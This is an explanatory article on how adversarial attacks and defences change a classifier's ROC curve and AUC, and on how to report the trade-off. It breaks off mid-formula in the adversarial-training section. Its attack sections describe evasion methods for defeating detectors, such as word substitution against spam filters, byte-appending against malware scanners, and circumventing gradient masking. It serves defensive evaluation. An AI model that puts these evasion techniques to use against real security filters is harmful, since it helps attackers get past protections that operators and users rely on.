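# How security controls and adversarial defences change a classifier's ROC curve and AUC, and how to report the trade-off

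## ROC curves, AUC and the four curves to compare

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two groups, such as malicious and harmless files, or fraudulent and ordinary payments. The positive class is the group the operator is looking for, and the negative class is everything else. People deliberately try to make many classifiers fail. For example, a malware author edits a file until the scanner passes it, and a spammer rewords a message until it reaches the inbox. Operators respond by training the classifier on attacked inputs, restricting the features it may use, filtering its inputs, or limiting what its outputs reveal. Each of these defences changes how well the system separates the two classes on both ordinary and attacked inputs, often improving separation on one while worsening it on the other.

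The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual tool for measuring such changes. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, which explains the name, and psychologists soon adopted it for experiments on perception. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted fewer than 50 papers a year that used the method through 1990 and nearly 8,000 in 2017.

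### From scores to a curve

Most classifiers compute a score for each input, and a higher score means stronger evidence that the input is positive. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, sensitivity or the hit rate, is the share of positives that the system flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so an operator who lowers it to catch more positives usually gets more false alarms too.

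The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose a classifier scores three positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Input that it newly flags | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | positive | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | negative | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | positive | 1 | 1/4 |
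| 0.3 | negative | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by a third for each positive and moves right by a quarter for each negative. A perfect classifier's curve would rise to the top left corner before moving right. On a large sample, scores unrelated to the true labels would trace the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

A deployed system runs at a single point on this curve, its operating point. With the threshold at 0.5, the example system catches two of the three positives and wrongly flags one of the four negatives. As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, how well the scores discriminate determines which curve the system is on, and the threshold determines where on that curve it sits. The distinction matters because a defence can change either one.

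### The area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. In the example, the curve has height 2/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 11/12, or 0.917.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs, and the positive has the higher score in eleven of them, all except the pair with the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.6. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the two calculations agree because AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive outranks a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. This holds for any distribution of scores, because only their order matters.

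In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the abnormal scan got the higher rating in 2,487, and 310 were tied. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because a five-step scale loses some of the order that a finer one would keep.

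TPR is calculated only from positives and FPR only from negatives, so the ROC curve does not depend on how common positives are. Curves can therefore be compared across datasets with different proportions of positives, but an operator cannot work out from AUC alone what share of alarms will be false.

### Two bell curves

A simple model makes the numbers easier to interpret. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a normal distribution and that both distributions have the same spread. Let d′ ("d-prime") be the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. Then

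AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The derivation is short. Draw one positive and one negative score and subtract the second from the first. The difference is itself normal, with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(d′/√2). When the spreads differ, the same argument puts the root of the summed variances in the denominator. *Resolving power* (2023) uses human height as an everyday case. Women average 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1, and men 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6. Someone who had to pick out the man from a random pair by height alone would be right 90.6% of the time, so height has an AUC of 0.906 as a classifier of sex.

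With equal spreads, a d′ of 1, 2 or 3 gives an AUC of 0.760, 0.921 or 0.983. The AUC scale is compressed at the top, so small losses there are easy to underrate. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the reverse formula, d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where z is the inverse of Φ, and credits it to the psychologist John Swets. By that formula, a defence that lowers AUC from 0.98 to 0.95 reduces separation by 0.58 standard deviations, about four times the 0.15 lost when AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.77.

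### Moved scores and damaged rankings

The ROC curve and AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves both unchanged. Replacing each score s in the seven-input example with (1 + s)/2 gives the positives scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and the negatives 0.80, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. AUC is still 0.917. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, the system now flags every input. FPR rises from 1/4 to 4/4, and accuracy falls from 5/7 to 3/7. If every original score is halved instead, the system flags nothing at that threshold and misses all three positives.

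Moving the threshold to 0.75 in the first case, or to 0.25 in the second, restores the old operating point exactly, so neither failure calls for a better classifier. The practical check after adding a defence is therefore to reset the threshold so that FPR on clean data matches its old value, and then compare TPR. A comparison at the old threshold mixes the effect of shifted scores with any change in how well the classifier separates the classes, and moving the threshold may be enough to fix an alarming result.

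The word "strictly" matters because a change that merges scores creates ties and can destroy ranking information. If the example system released only its decision at the 0.5 threshold, its ROC curve would have one interior point, joined by straight lines to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and AUC would fall to 0.708.

The change also has to be the same for every input. A defence that raises the scores of one kind of input, such as messages in a particular language, reorders pairs in which only one input is of that kind. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, showed how much such a difference can distort a pooled AUC. Their cancer classifier had an AUC of 0.838 on American exams and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on the two sets combined. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British exams and 0.9% of the American ones, and the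 model had learned to give British exams higher scores. About three quarters of all pairs in the combined set matched a British exam with cancer against an American exam without it, so the country alone was enough to rank many of them correctly.

The researchers then retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries. AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but the combined AUC fell by 0.025 to 0.920. Someone measuring a defence's effect only by combined AUC could likewise record a loss when the model had improved on every group in the data.

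When a defence ranks some positives below some negatives within a group, no threshold can separate them, and the operator has to accept more false alarms or fewer detections. Fixing the ranking requires changing the scores themselves, by retraining or by adding information.

### The left edge of the curve

Where a defence damages the ROC curve matters as much as how much damage it does. Suppose one defence swaps the scores of the positive at 0.7 and the negative at 0.6, and another swaps the scores of the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.3. Each defence puts exactly one positive-negative pair in the wrong order.

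| Scores | AUC | TPR at zero FPR | Average TPR for FPR up to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.917 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 swapped | 0.833 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 swapped | 0.833 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two defences lower AUC by the same amount, but for an operator who can tolerate no false alarms, the first halves the detection rate and the second leaves it unchanged.

Security classifiers usually operate near the left edge of the ROC curve, where the FPR is low, because they process many inputs and most are harmless. A scanner that checks a million harmless files a day raises 10,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Nobody could run it at an FPR of 40%, so its detection rate there doesn't matter in practice, but that part of the curve still counts towards AUC.

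The best-known statement of the case comes from research on membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Here the classifier is the attacker's tool, and the positives are the training records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members, but it did no better than chance at every FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members. An attack that identified one member in a thousand with certainty and guessed on the rest would be a real breach of privacy, yet its AUC would be barely above one half.

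Carlini and colleagues recommended drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR region at the left edge visible, and reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%. Both recommendations also apply to defenders' classifiers. To measure TPR at 0.1% FPR, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 0.1% of negatives score above it, then calculates the share of positives that score above it.

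Partial AUC is a compromise between that single point and the full area. It is the area under the curve from an FPR of zero to some limit, and dividing it by that limit gives the average TPR over the range, as in the table above. Other scalings exist, so a partial AUC is hard to interpret without its range and scaling. When two curves cross, the choice of range can also determine which has the higher partial AUC.

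Later work on membership inference has largely adopted these measures. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports TPR at low FPR and partial AUC as its main results, with full AUC as a supplement. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), a comparison of attacks by full AUC was inconclusive, but at low FPR quantile regression performed best on all the datasets. Some earlier papers reported results at false positive rates between 3% and 40%, which Carlini and colleagues judged too high to mean much in practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives rates above 10% as an example of a region that is irrelevant in practice. Even 1% may be too high for a filter that handles a large volume of inputs.

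In the two-normal model, classifiers with the same AUC can have very different TPRs at low FPR. If the positives' and negatives' scores have equal spread, an AUC of 0.921 implies a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%. With the means adjusted to keep AUC at 0.921, TPR at the same FPR is 66% if the positives' scores spread twice as widely as the negatives', and 7% if they spread half as widely. A defence can therefore leave AUC unchanged and still greatly reduce TPR at the FPR where the system operates.

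Full AUC is worth reporting alongside low-FPR figures, though it is a poor substitute for them. It uses every positive-negative pair in the test set, whereas an FPR of 0.1% measured on 1,000 negatives depends on a single negative, so low-FPR figures need larger samples and confidence intervals. AUC can also be calculated without guessing which threshold a future operator will want.

### Attackers, and the four curves

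Everything so far concerns inputs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make the classifier err, such as an image with faint added noise or a malicious program padded with harmless code. How much harm such inputs do depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can search for weaknesses in ways that one who sees only its decisions cannot. In many security settings the attack is one-sided. For example, malware authors disguise malware, but nobody disguises harmless software as malware.

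The perturbation budget, often written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. For images, it is commonly a cap on how much any pixel value may change, such as 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Numerical distances fit programs and text less well, so the budget may instead be a list of permitted edits. Readers need to know the threat model and budget to interpret a result under attack, because almost any classifier looks robust against a weak enough attacker.

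The ROC curve measured on unaltered data is the clean curve, and the one measured on data altered under a stated threat model is the attacked curve. Comparing a system with and without a defence therefore takes four curves:

| | Clean data | Attacked data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the defence** | undefended clean | undefended attacked |
| **With the defence** | defended clean | defended attacked |

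Two differences summarise the trade-off. The clean drop is the undefended classifier's performance on clean data minus the defended classifier's. The attacked gain is the defended classifier's performance under attack minus the undefended classifier's. Either difference can be negative, and either can be calculated using AUC, partial AUC or TPR at a fixed FPR.

Both attacked curves must use the same threat model, but the altered inputs should normally be built separately for each system. Inputs built to fool the undefended classifier may fail against the defended one simply because they were not designed for it. For a fair comparison, the attack on the defended system should be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence.

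The choice of measure can reverse the verdict. Take a hypothetical system that follows the equal-spread normal model, with the separations below.

| Curve | d′ | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended clean | 3.0 | 0.983 | 75% |
| Defended clean | 2.5 | 0.961 | 57% |
| Undefended attacked | 0.5 | 0.638 | 3% |
| Defended attacked | 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |

The defence lowers AUC by about 0.02 on clean data and raises it by about 0.22 under attack, so the gain is about ten times the loss. At an FPR of 1%, however, the gain is slightly smaller than the loss, with detection falling by 18 percentage points on clean data and rising by 17 under attack.

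## What an attack does to the curve, and how to measure it

An attacker changes a ROC curve by changing the classifier's scores. At any fixed threshold, lowering the positives' scores reduces TPR without changing FPR, so the point for that threshold moves straight down. Raising the negatives' scores increases FPR instead, which moves the point to the right.

### One-sided and two-sided attacks

The direction the points move depends on the attacker's goal. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, separate attacks on integrity, which get malicious inputs past the classifier, from attacks on availability, which deny legitimate users the service. A spammer attacks integrity and alters only spam. Someone who wants a competitor's payments blocked attacks availability and tries to make harmless inputs look malicious. A two-sided attack alters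 both malicious and harmless inputs.

The attacked class is sometimes the negative one. Biggio and his co-authors tested a system that verifies identity from a face and a fingerprint, where genuine users are the positives and impostors are the attackers. They simulated a perfect fake of one trait by replacing the impostor's matching score for that trait with a genuine user's score. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, a perfect fake face raised the share of impostors accepted to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%, while TPR stayed at 90%. Real fakes are imperfect, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

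The two-normal model shows how much it matters whether an attack is one-sided or two-sided. Suppose the classes start 3 standard deviations apart, the operator has set the threshold for a clean FPR of 1%, and the attacker can shift any score by 2 standard deviations.

| Attack | d′ | AUC | TPR at the old threshold | FPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 1% |
| Positives lowered | 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 1% |
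| Positives lowered, negatives raised | −1 | 0.240 | 9% | 37% |

The same attacker, with the same power over each input, can produce an AUC of 0.760 or 0.240, depending on which classes it alters. Neither figure means much unless the report states which classes those were. Image benchmarks usually count any misclassification as a success for the attacker, so they alter inputs from every class. The resulting two-sided AUC would overstate the danger to a malware scanner, which faces one-sided attacks.

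AUC falls to 0.240 in the last row because the attack pushes the average score of positives below that of negatives. On clean data, an AUC that far below 0.5 would usually suggest swapped labels. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC under this attack to 0.760, but it is not a defence, because it would lower AUC on clean inputs from 0.983 to 0.017 and an attacker who learned of it would push scores the other way.

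AUC also depends on the share of inputs that the attacker alters. For a one-sided attack, AUC on mixed data is the weighted average of the clean and attacked values. If attackers disguise only a tenth of the positives, the second row of the table gives 0.9 × 0.983 + 0.1 × 0.760 = 0.961. The loss looks mild even though 91% of the disguised positives get past the threshold.

### Attacks that stop at the threshold

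The earlier seven-input example has positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, negatives at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5. An attacker who knows the threshold only needs to lower a positive's score to just below it. After the attack, the positives score 0.49, 0.49 and 0.4, and the system catches none of them. Yet each still scores higher than three of the four negatives, so AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

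The curve drawn from these inputs is also misleading about the effect of lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, it shows all three positives caught with one false alarm, exactly as on clean data. But if an operator lowered the threshold to 0.4, the attacker would reduce the positives' scores to just below 0.4. If the threat model lets the attacker push every positive's score to 0, all the positives rank below all the negatives and AUC is 0.

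Inputs aimed at one threshold therefore give one valid point on the attacked curve, here a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 1/4. The rest of the curve applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt when the threshold changes.

Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *AdAUC*, illustrate this with an attack that cuts accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762. The figures fit a set of ten inputs, three in one class and seven in the other, with 15 of the 21 positive-negative pairs ranked correctly before the attack and 16 after it. Lowering positives' scores and raising negatives' scores can never correct a misranked pair, so the attack must have raised at least one positive's score or lowered at least one negative's. This can happen in an attack on accuracy because, once an input is misclassified, how far its score is past the threshold doesn't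 affect accuracy.

There are two sound ways to draw the whole attacked curve. One is to repeat the attack at each threshold of interest and record the share of positives that the attacker fails to push below it. An operator who cares only about FPRs of 0.1% and 1% may need just two runs.

The other is to ignore thresholds and make each positive's score as low as the budget permits. Write s(x) for the score of input x, and m(x) for the lowest score that any permitted alteration of x can reach. A positive evades a threshold t exactly when m(x) is below t, so

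attacked TPR at t = share of positives with m(x) ≥ t.

The evaluator can then use the same altered inputs at every threshold. For a two-sided attack, the evaluator also finds the highest score M(x) that each negative can reach. The worst-case AUC is the ordinary AUC calculated from m(x) for the positives and M(x) for the negatives.

AUC compares every positive with every negative. Hou and colleagues treat this coupling as the main obstacle to training a classifier against attacks on AUC, but it doesn't complicate measurement. The attacker can plan each positive's alteration separately, because the lowest score a positive can reach is the best choice whichever negative it is compared with.

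Research on out-of-distribution detection, which separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, already assumes a one-sided attack, in which the attacker raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs and leaves familiar ones unchanged. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines worst-case AUC as the lowest AUC attainable when the attacker can change only the unfamiliar inputs, raising the model's confidence on each as far as the attack budget allows. This definition doesn't depend on a threshold.

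### Pinch-down under a sustained campaign

When attackers send altered inputs in bulk, the middle of the ROC curve can sink towards the diagonal while the two ends move less. Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) call this a pinch-down in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*.

Their explanation starts from a simple model. Scores run evenly from −10 to 10, the two classes are equally common, and an input's true class is the sign of its score plus some random noise. With the threshold at 0, the classifier is right 93% of the time, and most of its errors have scores close to 0. In the simulated campaign, errors of the same kind become so frequent that they make up half of each class. Working through the model gives these points:

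| Threshold | Clean FPR | Clean TPR | Campaign FPR | Campaign TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 60% | 1.3% | 32% |
| 0 | 7% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| −4 | 40% | 99.8% | 68% | 98.7% |

Under attack, the classifier does no better than chance at the threshold in use. Scores far from that threshold still carry information, because few of the adversarial inputs have scores there. AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.70, which understates how badly the deployed system performs.

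The pinch can lie off the diagonal, because the share of negatives misclassified determines its horizontal position and the share of positives misclassified determines its vertical position. In a one-sided version of the model, negatives are unaffected and 62.5% of positives are misclassified, so the old operating point has an FPR of 7% and a TPR of 37.5%.

Echauz and colleagues reproduced the pinch with a network that tells handwritten 1s from other digits. In a second experiment, they appended data to files until a malware detector that reads raw bytes misclassified them with a confidence above 0.97, which produced 512 false positives and 524 false negatives. These files scored at the extremes of the range, with none near the threshold. The whole curve dropped to around the diagonal instead of pinching, although natural and forced errors together made up only 37.5% of the inputs.

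The contrast matches the seven-input example. Attackers who stop at the threshold damage the curve mostly at that point, while those who push well past it destroy the ranking everywhere. Stopping at the threshold may be more common for images, where a large change would be visible. Attackers who append bytes to a program can add as many as they like, provided that it still runs.

No threshold undoes a pinch. The researchers' remedy was to re-estimate, for each range of scores, which class was now more common there, and to reverse the classifier's decisions wherever the answer had changed. This brought both curves part of the way back. It requires fresh labels from the campaign itself, though, and those may arrive days late. It also assumes that the attackers carry on as before, and they have every reason to change once the reversals take effect. (Reversing decisions in ordinary conditions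 does harm, which the section on input filters takes up.)

### Performance against attack strength

A ROC curve measured under attack applies to only one perturbation budget, and the right budget is often a guess. Evaluators therefore usually repeat the measurement over a range of budgets and plot performance against budget.

Biggio and colleagues did this for eight spam filters, which they trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000 by date. Each filter used either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, with a vocabulary of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and scored a message by adding up the weights of the words present in it. The simulated spammer knew the weights and could change a limited number of words per message, by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam.

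The best attack on a filter of this kind is easy to compute. The spammer goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and makes every change that lowers the score until they reach the limit. The measure was partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. The eight filters performed almost equally on clean mail, but their results separated as the limit rose, with logistic regression using 20,000 words clearly ahead throughout. Partial AUC had fallen to zero for every filter by 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter.

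Strength curves can also cross. The same researchers tested an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like, and let the attacker add malicious packets to its training data. They measured attack strength as the share of training packets that were malicious. A setting that fitted the training data closely did slightly better with no attack, but it fell behind a smoother setting once the share reached about 1%. The smoother setting's performance barely changed until the share passed 30%. The choice between them depends on whether an attacker could plausibly control 1% of the training packets.

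Crossings are also common among published image defences. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving the budget away from the standard value changed the rank of nearly every defence they compared. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the budget limited the overall size of the change. The defences were ranked by accuracy, so each used one decision rule. For a detector with an adjustable threshold, attacked TPR depends on both FPR and budget. An attacked ROC curve fixes the budget, while a strength curve usually fixes FPR or averages over a range of FPRs.

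Producing a strength curve at a single threshold takes little compute, since one run of a minimum-norm attack is enough. The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err on each input. Sorting the inputs by the size of that change gives the whole curve, because the attack fails on an input at every budget smaller than the change that input requires.

### Why a measured attacked AUC is an upper bound

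In the spam example, unusually, the researchers could compute the attacker's best move exactly. For a neural network, finding the lowest score an attacker can reach is generally intractable, so evaluators search for it. The search finds scores the attacker can reach but may miss the lowest, so the measured AUC under attack is at or above the true worst case for the test set. A high AUC may therefore result from a strong defence or a poor search.

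Attacks give an upper bound on the worst-case AUC, and a proof can give a lower bound. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports both. The upper bound, called the adversarial AUC, comes from running attacks. The guaranteed AUC is the lower bound, calculated by passing the full range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, to find a limit that no score can exceed.

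For some networks, a minimum AUC under attack is easy to prove. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses a network whose score never changes by more than the input does. An attacker with budget ε can therefore lower a positive's score or raise a negative's score by at most ε. Lowering every positive's clean score by ε, raising every negative's by ε and recalculating AUC gives the guaranteed minimum without running an attack.

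These guarantees are still limited. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a proof usually covers only the particular examples tested. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper, adds that one leading method typically covers only changes too small for a person to notice. In practice, most attacked curves are estimated from attacks alone, without a proof, and the gap between the measured AUC and the worst case has several common causes.

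The simplest source of error is a weak attack. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, brings the result back within the allowed perturbation if necessary, and repeats. With too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, it can stop before finding the most damaging change. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, also attribute biased results to unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets.

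Gradient masking is harder to spot. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker's search without removing the alterations that would fool the classifier. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an image classifier whose accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.7% under a version of PGD, but to 40.2% under a combination of attacks. The model's raw scores were so large that its confidence in the correct class rounded to 1 and nearly all the gradients rounded to 0. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

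This division changes none of the model's decisions. In a two-class detector, it would also preserve the order of the scores, so the clean ROC curve would not change. Large raw scores therefore don't make a detector more robust, but they can make its ROC curve under attack look excellent. If a detector outputs probabilities, the attack should work on the raw scores before they are converted.

The most serious problem is testing a defence with attacks that aren't adapted to it. Suppose an operator puts a noise-removing filter in front of a classifier and tests it with images designed to fool the classifier alone. The filter may remove the alterations, and the ROC curve under attack will look good. An attacker who knows about the filter would search for alterations that survive it. If the filter's gradient is unusable, the attacker can run the filter normally but treat it as if it changed nothing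 when computing gradients. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average over many random draws.

Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker fully knows how the defence works, and should attack the whole system from end to end. They let the defender keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that the attacker cannot extract, much as cryptographers publish the algorithm and hide the key. They see very limited value in results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

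These faults distort the comparison between the two attacked curves. Researchers developed the standard attacks on ordinary models, so the undefended attacked curve is likely to be nearly accurate and the defended one is likely to be too high, which inflates the defence's gain under attack. In the hypothetical system at the end of the previous section, the defended classifier had a d′ of 1.5 under attack, and the gain in TPR at an FPR of 1% was 17 percentage points. If a better attack lowered d′ to 1.0, the gain would shrink to 6 points, while the drop in TPR on clean inputs would still be 18 points.

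### Checking the attack

Testing can expose many poor attacks, but it can't prove that no better attack exists. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors compiled a long checklist from evaluations that later failed. The table restates the checks that apply most directly to an attacked ROC curve.

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| A larger budget makes the attack less successful | The search is faulty |
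| A very large budget still leaves useful detection | The search is faulty, since an unlimited attacker can replace the input altogether |
| Doubling the number of steps lowers the scores further | The search stopped too early |
| A single-step attack beats a many-step one | The many-step attack has poor settings |
| An attack that uses no gradients, or random guessing, beats a gradient attack | The defence masks gradients |
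| Inputs built against a similar, undefended model work better than direct attacks | The defence masks gradients |
| Attacks on a randomised defence fail even with the randomness switched off | The attack is not working at all |

They warn that an evaluation can pass every check and still be wrong, so the list cannot replace an attack designed for the defence being tested.

They also advise combining attacks input by input, which can change an AUC a great deal. In the seven-input example, suppose one attack lowers only the positive at 0.9, to 0.05, and another lowers only the positive at 0.7, also to 0.05. Either attack alone leaves an AUC of 7/12, or 0.583. A real attacker would use whichever works on each input. Taking the lowest score found for each positive gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, and an AUC of 0.25.

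Croce and Hein's AutoAttack package automates much of this for image classifiers. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last uses random search without gradients. The user has no settings to tune, which removes one common source of weak results. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for any new defence.

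The package needs changes before it can measure AUC. One of its PGD versions divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, so it cannot run on a detector with only two classes. The package also searches for misclassified inputs, so its results depend on one decision rule. An evaluator who wants the full attacked curve can keep the automatic step sizes and random search but use them to optimise the raw score. The 2020 study of out-of-distribution detection used the same step-size method in this way, to maximise confidence, and kept the worst result for each input across several attacks.

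### How far published defences fell

Independent tests have repeatedly found published defences weaker than claimed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that, in early tests, adaptive attacks evaded ten proposed detection methods, then bypassed seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and broke all thirteen defences in a later study.

Published results can overstate a classifier's accuracy under attack slightly or severely. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers, and found lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. These accuracies were measured at a fixed decision rule, so they don't translate into a particular loss of AUC.

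Recent work suggests that the problem persists, though the known gaps are smaller where AutoAttack is already the standard. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes measured robustness as particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack on 13 held-out defences. The combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 when the budget limited the overall size of the change, and on up to 10 when it limited the change to each pixel. Even a careful AutoAttack result is therefore an upper bound on robustness, which a better search may lower.

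The same mistake has reappeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training data. Earlier evaluations used fixed attacks with fixed settings, even though the defences altered the gradients those attacks follow. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

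Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives. The robust accuracy of the best-known early example, a CIFAR-10 model, fell only from 47% to 44% under AutoAttack, and the strongest models in that comparison were trained with variations of the same method.

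## What adversarial training does to clean and attacked AUC

Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered but that keep their original labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective ways to make neural networks robust, but note that it often lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Researchers measure AUC and detection at a fixed FPR less often than accuracy. In the measurements that exist, the loss on clean inputs ranges from almost nothing to more than half of all detections.

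### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss on the training data. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: the average over i of [ the maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here h(x) is the model's score for input x, y is the true label, ℓ is the loss, and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within the budget ε. The maximum is the attack and the minimum is the training, so researchers call this a min-max problem. In practice the two alternate:

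1. Draw a small batch of training inputs.
2. Attack each input with several steps of PGD, using the model's current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered inputs, with their original labels.
4. Move the weights one step in the direction that reduces this loss.
5. Repeat with a new batch and a new attack, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Step 2 slows training because every PGD step needs its own gradient. The attack used in this step also determines the kind and size of change the model learns to resist.

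In this pure form, the model never trains on a clean input. A simple compromise is to minimise a weighted sum of the clean loss and the attacked loss. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, splits the objective differently:

ℓ(h(x), y) + β × the maximum over permitted x′ of KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises the model when altering an input changes its predicted probabilities, with the change measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty doesn't use the label, so it applies even where the clean answer was wrong. A larger β puts more weight on stable outputs and less on clean accuracy. Each value of β produces a different model with its own clean and attacked ROC curves.

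Adversarial training may sacrifice some clean performance without improving robustness. Wang and colleagues identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose classification an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the perturbations to those images during training barely changed the model's final robustness and, with a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations to the other images made the model much less robust. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether clean AUC would also improve.

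### Training for AUC instead of accuracy

The losses above treat each input separately, whereas AUC depends on how positives rank against negatives. As the previous section described, an attack can lower accuracy while raising AUC. Hou and colleagues argue that training on such attacks may therefore fail to protect AUC. Their method, AdAUC, minimises a loss over pairs:

the average over all positive-negative pairs of (1 − (s⁺ − s⁻))²

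where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores, each between 0 and 1. A pair contributes nothing only if the positive scores 1 and the negative scores 0.

Training on positive-negative pairs is awkward. A dataset with 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives has nine million pairs, and the gradient for each positive depends on the scores of all the negatives. Neural networks learn from small batches, which contain only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

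The squared loss offers a way around this. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average scores of the two classes, and V⁺ and V⁻ their variances. Expanding the square and averaging over every pair gives

V⁺ + V⁻ + (1 + μ⁻ − μ⁺)².

The pairs have disappeared, but the averages and variances still depend on the whole dataset and change whenever the weights do. AdAUC therefore learns three extra numbers alongside the weights. The first two, a and b, track the average scores of positives and negatives. They turn each variance into an average of single-input terms, because V⁺ is the smallest value that the average of (s⁺ − a)² can take, and likewise for V⁻ and b. The third, α, deals with the remaining square. Writing m for μ⁻ − μ⁺,

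(1 + m)² = the maximum over α of [1 + 2(1 + α)m − α²],

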